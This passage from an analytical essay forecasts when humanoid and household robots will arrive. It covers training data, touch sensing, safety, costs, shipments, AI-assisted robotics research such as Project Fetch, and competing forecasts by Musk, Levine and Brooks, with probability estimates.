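
| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
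| Packing a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |

GEN-1 also had better algorithms and learned from its own attempts, so data alone does not explain its results. Some other tasks the company tried did not reach 99%.

The amount of data needed for each new task is falling too. On ten short tasks, such as opening jars and working zippers, GEN-1.5 succeeded in 59% of attempts on average after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. After brief training on five minutes of demonstrations per task, it succeeded in 83%. These tasks are much shorter than making a bed, but the results weaken the assumption that a robot needs a large dataset for every chore.

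### Why an hour of video is not an hour of robot experience

A video of a woman washing a glass shows where her hands went, but it doesn't record how hard she gripped the glass or the motor commands a robot would need to make the same movements with differently shaped hands. It also shows few of the mistakes a robot would make, so a robot can learn little from it about recovering from them.

How much this matters depends on the skill. Figure's robots learned to navigate from human video alone, but Figure only had to convert the video into walking speeds and directions. Finger movements are harder to convert. Human video can still help a robot handle unfamiliar objects. In Nvidia's *GR00T N1.5*, the model succeeded in 15% of attempts with a new object at first, and in 55% after further training that included human video of such objects.

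Physical Intelligence found that its models benefited from human video only once they had trained on enough varied robot data. Without that training, the network represented human and robot movements as unrelated. As the robot data became more diverse, the two representations began to overlap and the robots performed better. Human video may therefore increase the value of robot data without replacing it.

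GEN-1 seems to contradict this, since its pretraining included no robot data. But Generalist AI gave people wearable devices instead of just filming them, and it recorded demonstrations for GEN-1.5 with handheld grippers. A recording of a person picking up a cup with a gripper is much closer to what a robot would do than ordinary video is.

Nobody has established how many hours of video are equivalent to one hour of robot data. If it took ten hours of Index video, closing the gap at the present rate of collection would take about 480 years. If that rate doubled every year, it would take just under nine years, only about three and a half more than before. The result therefore depends more on whether collection keeps growing than on the exact ratio, unless robots need something that no amount of video can supply.

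### Hands and touch

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded iRobot, thinks video lacks essential information about touch. His September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* argued that the billions of dollars going into training would not make the current humanoids dexterous. People handle objects largely by touch. The human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, according to a Fortune (2025) article on the essay, and a camera records none of their signals. A film of someone picking up an egg shows the fingers stop closing, but not how hard they press.

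Teleoperation often has the same weakness. Generalist AI notes that operators move slowly partly because the controls give them no sense of force. So some of the data that Goldberg counted as real robot experience came from people who could not feel what the robot was holding.

Robot makers have responded by adding sensors. Figure 03 has a camera in each palm, which can see an object when the hand blocks the head's view. Its fingertips can detect a force of about three grams, according to Particle.news' *Figure 03 Debuts as General-Purpose Humanoid With Helix AI and Tactile Hands*. Figure says this hardware lets Helix 02 handle individual pills and push a precise volume out of a syringe, as *Figure makes new technology breakthrough for humanoid robots* reports. These sensors let the robot learn about touch later, from its own practice, although Index's videos still contain no touch data.

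The results of 2026 count against the strongest version of Brooks's claim. Robots pretrained on recordings of people have packed phones and folded boxes hundreds of times in a row. A model can evidently learn much about force from visible effects, such as a sponge changing shape or a lid starting to turn, and can correct a loose grip when the object begins to slip.

Brooks was writing about human-level dexterity, though, and in most of these tasks the hand is in view. His argument is strongest for jobs where the hand works out of sight, such as finding a key at the bottom of a bag or fastening a button behind someone's neck. A fair test would run the same robot on one of these jobs with its touch sensors on and then off. If it succeeded equally well both times, it could do the job without touch. If it failed both times, its sensors or its training would be inadequate, as Brooks would expect.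 Tesla's continuing trouble with Optimus's hands suggests that the mechanical problem is also unsolved.

### Batteries, falls and repairs

Figure 03 runs for five hours on a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery, according to Sacra's *Figure AI*, so it uses about 460 watts on average. The battery is heavy, and a bigger one would make the legs work harder. But a home robot can recharge between chores, and Figure 03 charges through its feet while standing on a pad. Short battery life therefore raises the cost of using a robot more than it limits what the robot can do.

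Falls are a more serious problem. Figure 03 weighs 61 kilograms. If its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres in a fall, the energy released is

61 × 9.8 × 0.8 ≈ 480 joules

which is about as much as a 5-kilogram weight dropped from nearly ten metres. Cutting the power does not help, because a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot until someone invents a safer design. That rules out helping an elderly man out of a chair. It also makes it hard to collect the data that such help would require.

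Agility wants the next version of its Digit robot to operate more safely in spaces shared with people, lift heavier loads and charge faster, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). Customers should first get access to the new version in 2027. A wheeled robot with a low centre of mass would avoid much of the danger but could not climb stairs.

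Repairs limit how much work a robot does over its life. Figure's robots at the BMW factory had reliability problems in the forearm and wrist, where many motors and cables share a small space. Better software can reduce wear by moving the arm more gently, but it cannot fix a frayed cable. Agility assumes that a Digit robot will last five years, but this version has not reached customers, so nobody can confirm that yet.

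### Price and factory output

Agility's accounts show unusually clearly what a working humanoid costs, because the company had to publish its finances before it listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 5 November 2026. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) puts its 2025 sales at $1.8 million and its operating loss at $140 million. 智东西's *开盘大涨近80%！美国人形机器人第一股来了* (2026) adds that its gross profit was still negative, so the robots cost more to supply than customers paid for them.

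A customer can rent the new Digit for about $8,500 a month or buy it for about $200,000. Agility estimates that over five years it will take in $535,000 from a rented robot and $400,000 from one it sells, including installation, software and maintenance. At $102,000 a year in rent, a robot costs $51 an hour if it works a single shift, or 2,000 hours a year, and $17 an hour if it works 6,000 hours. If it is half as fast as a person, it has to work 6,000 hours a year to match someone who costs $34 an hour.

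The company's three-year, $300 million order for 1,000 robots works out to $100,000 per robot per year, which is consistent with these prices. GeekWire notes that the order depends on Agility reaching certain milestones.

Brooks doubts that robot prices can fall the way computer prices did. Chips became cheaper because engineers kept shrinking their parts, but a machine that lifts boxes must be large enough to lift them. He allows that robots may be about four times as large as they need to be, and that shrinking them might eventually reduce the price to a quarter (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). This argument covers only size. Mass production can also lower prices, and 1X already sells the lighter NEO for $20,000, a tenth of Digit's price.

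Production of humanoid robots is growing quickly, but only a small share go to factories and warehouses. Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. The Chinese maker AGIBOT shipped about 9,700 and Unitree more than 7,000. Entertainment, research and data collection accounted for over 60% of the total. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and warehouses and logistics for 5%, or about 4,000 robots combined.

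TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) puts shipments for the same six months at about 19,100, fairly close to Counterpoint's total, but reports that over 70% went to industrial and commercial uses. The disagreement about uses may be mostly a matter of labels, because hiring out a robot to dance at a shopping centre is a commercial use. Counterpoint's narrower categories give a better idea of how many robots do physical work.

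American makers produce far fewer. Barrientos reports in *Figure Claims 12,000 Humanoid Robots Per Year* that Figure has gone from building one robot a day to one an hour. The same article gives its output as 55 a week, or about 2,900 a year, which is about a quarter of the 12,000 in the title. Agility plans to build about 800 of its new Digit robots in 2027 and 7,000 by 2030, roughly doubling each year.

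On these figures, a lack of manufacturing capacity is not keeping general-purpose robots out of homes. Makers can already build tens of thousands of humanoids a year, and they sell most of them for performance or research. Capacity would become a limit if a robot learned to do housework well. At 50,000 robots a year, supplying one to each of 100 million homes would take 2,000 years, even if none wore out.

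### AI that does robotics research

AI models now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, so they might also speed up robotics. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested this by giving two teams of four employees, none of them robotics experts, a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use the Claude model. That team completed seven of eight tasks, and the other completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors, which was surprisingly difficult.

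Neither team's robot fetched the ball by itself. The experiment is also weak evidence about how much Claude helped, because there were only two teams and one talented programmer could have caused the difference between them.

The follow-up produced a much larger effect. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, gave the robot to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, without a human team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved commands. Four tasks had taken the team without Claude 361 minutes and the team with Claude 181 minutes. The model finished them in 9 minutes and 35 seconds and wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude.

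Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but controlled it poorly. People steering the robot by hand had learned to nudge the ball gently, watch where it rolled and adjust. Ilie and colleagues point out that none of the tasks involved low-level control, such as training a new policy for the legs. The experiment therefore shows that AI can remove much of the programming work around a robot, but gives little evidence about whether AI can invent a better way to move one.

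The effect on the whole field depends on how much of the work is programming. If AI makes a fraction *p* of a project *k* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the project as a whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

Suppose that 60% of a robotics project is reading, coding and analysis, and 40% is trials on real robots. If AI makes the first part 20 times faster, the whole project goes 2.3 times faster. Even if the first part took no time, the project would go only 2.5 times faster. AI would help more by reducing the need for trials, for instance with better simulators or models that learn from fewer examples. If it also halved the time spent on trials, the speed-up would rise to 4.3 times. The five-minute training sets for GEN-1.5 are a step in that direction, although people designed that model.

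Some of the remaining trials go faster with more robots. One robot needs at least 25 hours to make 300 attempts at folding towels, while 25 robots need only about one hour. Robots can also divide up the work of collecting data on slippery or fragile objects, provided that someone resets the scene between attempts. Developing new hands is slower, because engineers have to machine and assemble each version, then test it until it breaks, before they know what to change.

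Durability tests are the hardest to shorten. A robot that will work three hours a day at home can run day and night in a laboratory and complete five years of movement in under eight months. But batteries age even when idle, rubber hardens, and pet hair gradually gets into the joints, so engineers will discover some faults only after a robot has spent years in someone's home.

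## Weighing the forecasts

Faults that take years to appear will not stop a company from selling robots next year. A forecast of robots on sale and a forecast of robots that a family can rely on may therefore differ by a decade without contradicting each other. People who forecast the arrival of robots are predicting at least four different events:

- Customers can buy a humanoid robot.
- Robots do a few jobs well enough that people pay for the work.
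- A robot runs a household for months, doing whatever needs doing.
- Robots match people at any physical job.

Humanoids have been on sale for some time, but few buyers use them for physical work. Robots have also begun doing a few paid jobs. For example, DYNA's machines fold towels in commercial laundries. No robot runs a household yet, and none comes close to matching people at any physical job.

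### Who predicts what

Tesla's forecasts are mainly about production. According to Lambert, Elon Musk said in October 2026 that outside companies would get Optimus around the end of 2027, starting with dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial jobs. He also said the factory would need at least a year, possibly longer, to reach about 20,000 robots a week. Six weeks later, on 3 December, he told shareholders to expect a useful Optimus, made at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027, the earliest possible date under his October forecast, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

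Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor who co-founded Physical Intelligence, gave different forecasts for different events in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. He hoped that within one or two years a robot would be doing something people really wanted done. When Patel pressed him for the year a robot could run a house as well as a human housekeeper, he answered "I think five is a good median", which means 2030. He declined to estimate what share of all physical work robots could do by then.

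Levine's household robot would take standing instructions once, such as dinner at six and laundry on Saturdays, and then work for six months or a year. He thinks this requires some luck and a good combination of known ideas, but no profoundly new ones. He also expects robots to improve faster once they are in use, because the people working beside them will correct them. Physical Intelligence has found that even spoken instructions can help a competent robot learn.

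The roboticist Rodney Brooks reviewed his forecasts in mid-2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. Most of them give only an earliest date. He does not expect a robot that can get around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter, to be sold as an expensive product before 2030 or as an affordable one before 2035. His earliest date for a robot that helps elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, was 2028, but he now thinks it will take much longer because nobody has shown a robot doing even one of these tasks repeatedly. He also expects no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, which is the nearest thing to a forecast about a robot's character.

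Brooks (2026) predicts in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that over the decade to 2036 the dexterity of working robots "will remain pathetic" compared with that of human hands. He also expects walking humanoids to remain too unsafe to be near people unless someone invents new kinds of mechanism.

Brooks could be right about hands and legs and Levine still right about housework, because a robot on wheels with simple grippers might wash, tidy and cook well enough to run a house without stairs. So they disagree about how much housework needs good hands or close contact with people. Both have a commercial interest in the answer, since Levine's company makes AI models for robots and Brooks's company, Robust AI, sells simpler mobile robots for warehouses and factories.

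Brooks also wrote that no laboratory had shown a robot getting around real homes, because the "homes" in demonstrations were film sets with wide, clear walkways. Figure's trial in 30 rented homes a few weeks later weakens that objection, although lived-in homes would be a harder test.

The Economist's briefing *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* (26 November 2026) suggests that the robots may go into homes first, whereas Tesla plans to start in industry. Nobody can score the forecast in the title, because "sooner than you think" depends on when each reader expected the robots to arrive.

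In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss AI that could sustain itself without people. Such an AI would have to run and repair its own machines, which comes close to matching people at any physical job. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years. Lee disagrees. His median for the same event is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance within 20.

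| Event | Forecast |
|---|---|
| On sale | Tesla (October 2026): Optimus reaches outside companies around the end of 2027 |
| On sale, or paid work at a few jobs | The Economist (November 2026): "sooner than you think", perhaps first in the home |
| Paid work at a few jobs | Levine (September 2025): hoped for by 2026 or 2027 |
| Paid work at a few jobs | Tesla (December 2026): useful robots at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027 |
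| Running a household | Levine (September 2025): median of 2030 |
| Running a household (getting around it) | Brooks (January 2018): not before 2030, or 2035 at an affordable price |
| Running a household (physical care) | Brooks (January 2018): not before 2028; he now expects much later |
| Any physical job | Cotra: more likely than not within 10 years |
| Any physical job | Lee: median of 50 years |

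The Metaculus question on general AI doesn't fit any of these rows. Its only physical requirement is assembling a model car, so its forecast would be a poor guide to when robots could do housework.

### What became of the Optimus targets

In June 2024 Musk expected Tesla to have one or two thousand Optimus robots in its factories by 2025. In January 2025 he planned to build roughly 10,000 that year and was confident that several thousand would be doing useful things by December, according to Electrek (2026). Fortune (2025) reported that he then expected output to grow fivefold every year until it reached 100 million. At that rate, Tesla would have built 50,000 robots in 2026 and passed 100 million a year in 2031.

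Tesla's internal goal for 2025 was 5,000 robots, fewer than Musk had announced. KRDO cites reports that Tesla cut the goal to 2,000 within months and later reduced it again. Two supply-chain sources told Fast Company Middle East that Tesla had built close to 1,000 before it halted manufacturing, about a tenth of Musk's figure. In January 2026, Musk admitted that none of the robots was doing useful work in Tesla's factories.

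Tesla has since started a production line meant to build a million robots a year. But 易 (2026) notes in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that Tesla's report for the third quarter of 2026 gave no output, orders or revenue for Optimus and left the capacity entry blank. Tesla now plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in its "Optimus Academy". It once expected to build about that many in 2025 and put several thousand of them to work.

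Tesla has come closer to meeting its manufacturing targets than its autonomy targets. It aimed to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017 and got there about half a year late, according to Fortune (2026). Musk said Tesla's cars would be fully autonomous by 2018, but owners still have to supervise them. Tesla's date for building Optimus in large numbers therefore deserves more trust than its date for Optimus being useful. Tesla's delays are not evidence that humanoids are impossible to mass-produce, because Chinese makers shipped thousands of them in the same period.

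### The precedent of self-driving cars

Google launched its self-driving car project in 2009. Sixteen years later, in 2025, its successor, Waymo, served five major US cities, and Brooks believes it will reach its goal of ten in 2026. Physical Intelligence published its work on cleaning kitchens in new homes in April 2025. If household robots also took 16 years from that point, they would arrive in 2041. Lee similarly says that things like self-driving cars and pavement robots always take longer than people think.

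Waymo's cars also depend on human help that passengers don't see. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers earn around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. When a power cut hit San Francisco on 20 December 2025, the cars got past more than 7,000 dead traffic lights, but they sent requests for human confirmation faster than staff could respond, and stationary cars blocked junctions. A company with one help desk for thousands of home robots could face the same problem after a power cut or a bad software update.

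Tesla's robotaxis arrived later than promised. Musk said in January 2025 that the service would spread across much of the US that year. A year later Tesla had 500 robotaxis in two cities, and only some paid rides in Austin had no safety driver, as Fortune (2026) reports. In mid-2026 Brooks wrote that every Tesla taxi had a human driver on board or in a car following behind. That no longer seems right. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026) reports that the robotaxis had covered nearly 3.2 million driverless kilometres by the end of September. By then Tesla had also begun using its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, in Austin. Tesla staff still move stuck cars remotely.

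Brooks judges that his predictions have held up well and were slightly too optimistic overall. His method makes it easier to be right, because a "no earlier than" date is still correct if the event never happens. His scoring also depends on definitions. In 2018 he predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi service would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point. Passengers would probably say that Waymo already does this, but Brooks argues that a car with remote human helpers is not what companies had promised. Anyone forecasting household robots should decide in advance whether a robot with remote helpers counts.

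Levine gives several reasons why robots could take less time than self-driving cars did. Engineers in 2009 could build a good demonstration, but their perception systems failed in new places. Today's systems generalise much better. Language models also supply some common sense, such as what a "slippery floor" sign implies. Finally, a robot can learn from its mistakes more safely at the sink than a car can on the road, where a mistake can kill someone. This last argument is strong for dishes and laundry but fails for lifting an elderly man out of bed, which suggests that robots will do housework long before they can care for people.

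### Whether the surprises in software carry over

Robot companies have promised too much, but most recent forecasts about AI software underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, in November 2026. AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic, since what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

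Forecasters have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI found that median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close to the actual results. For example, the forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%.

In January 2025, Musk forecast that Optimus would be useful within 11 months. If Tesla meets its current date, Optimus will have taken about three times as long, which is at the slow end of Todd's range. The claim about autonomous cars by 2018 is far outside that range.

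Todd's finding should apply to robotics software, including planning, conversation and writing control programs. A language model that learns a new task from one video is the kind of surprise he describes. The finding applies poorly to parts that wear out, such as gears and fingers, and to anything that requires millions of people to buy a machine and let it into their homes. Todd agreed with most forecasters that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Household robots depend on the same slow adoption.

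AI researchers' forecasts can also be right on average while physical skills lag. In an older survey, about six years before ChatGPT, 352 researchers estimated dates for 32 AI milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judges their answers about right overall. But AI was writing school essays before any machine had met the survey's standard for folding laundry.

### Four conditions by 2031

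To run a household, a robot must be skilled, reliable enough to work for weeks without rescue, and cheap enough for an ordinary family. Regulators, insurers and the family must also be willing to let it work near people. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine humanoids making beds and serving coffee in care homes in 2036, but warn that this will remain fiction unless robots are safe.

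Suppose a forecaster gives these chances of each condition being in place by the end of 2031: skill 70%, reliability 50%, cost 70% and permission 60%. The numbers are illustrative. If the conditions are independent, the chance of all four is

0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.15

or about 15%, although no single condition is less likely than a coin toss.

Reliability, price and permission are not independent. A reliable robot sells in larger numbers, which lowers its price, and a long record without injuries helps to win permission. A simple way to account for this is to assume that robotics is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly, and to estimate the chances separately for each case.

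| Condition | Overall | If progress is fast | If progress is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| Reliability | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Cost | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| Permission | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| All four | 27% | 52% | 2% |

The overall chance of each condition is the same as before, but correlation raises the chance of all four from 15% to 27%, the average of 52% and 2%. Even perfect correlation could not raise it above 50%, the chance of the least likely condition. It could also fall below 15% if meeting one condition made another less likely, for example if only very expensive hands were reliable.

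Breaking a forecast into steps can make anything look unlikely, because each extra step multiplies the overall probability by another number below one. The remedy is to estimate the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened. In this example, the chance of an affordable price rises from 70% to 85% if robots are already skilled and reliable.

Levine's median implies at least a 50% chance by 2030. If four independent conditions must all be met, each would need a chance of about 84%. He may have been thinking only of skill and reliability, in which case about 71% each would be enough.

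### What should change a forecaster's mind

| What to watch | Reason to expect robots earlier | Reason to expect them later |
|---|---|---|
| Unpractised chores | Outside testers find that a robot learns most new chores in lived-in homes | Robots still need separate training for each chore at the end of 2027 |
| Remote help | Makers publish logs showing that each robot needs less help every quarter | The number of helpers grows as fast as the number of robots |
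| Agility's accounts | Customers renew their contracts, and the robots earn more than they cost to supply | Customers delay orders, or injuries stop work |
| Optimus | Outside customers report useful work in 2027 | Tesla moves its date back by another year |
| Physical care | One robot safely helps many people out of bed, again and again | A serious injury leads insurers or regulators to withdraw permission |

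Agility's accounts are especially useful because a listed company must publish them every quarter, whether the news is good or bad. Black expects them to cover demand, mechanical and safety problems, and how the robots compare with human workers. He notes that similar reports helped investors follow the introduction of autonomous trucks.

Robotaxis will provide evidence too. Brooks is confident that driverless taxis will not reach 50 of the largest US cities in 2027. If they did, the main precedent for slow progress would look much weaker. A serious accident could strengthen it. General Motors suspended its Cruise robotaxis in late 2023, after one dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. It closed the business in December 2024.

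Tesla plans to put its AI5 chip in Optimus around April 2027, so the chip's progress offers an early check on the robot's timetable. EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) reports that production of the chip should start in the second quarter. A late start would make large-scale production of Optimus around Q4 2027 less likely, and it could be noticed months before Tesla had to acknowledge a delay to the robot.

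Bayes' rule gives the size of each change. If success on unpractised chores is three times as likely under fast progress as under slow progress, seeing such success would raise the chance of fast progress from 50% to 75%, and the chance of a household robot by 2031 from 27% to 39%. Evidence that is three times as likely under slow progress would lower the chance of a household robot by 2031 to 14%. In October Musk promised that a video of Optimus doing tasks nobody had programmed in advance would come within a month or two. Tesla could film a few successes under either fast or slow progress, so the video should hardly change the forecast.
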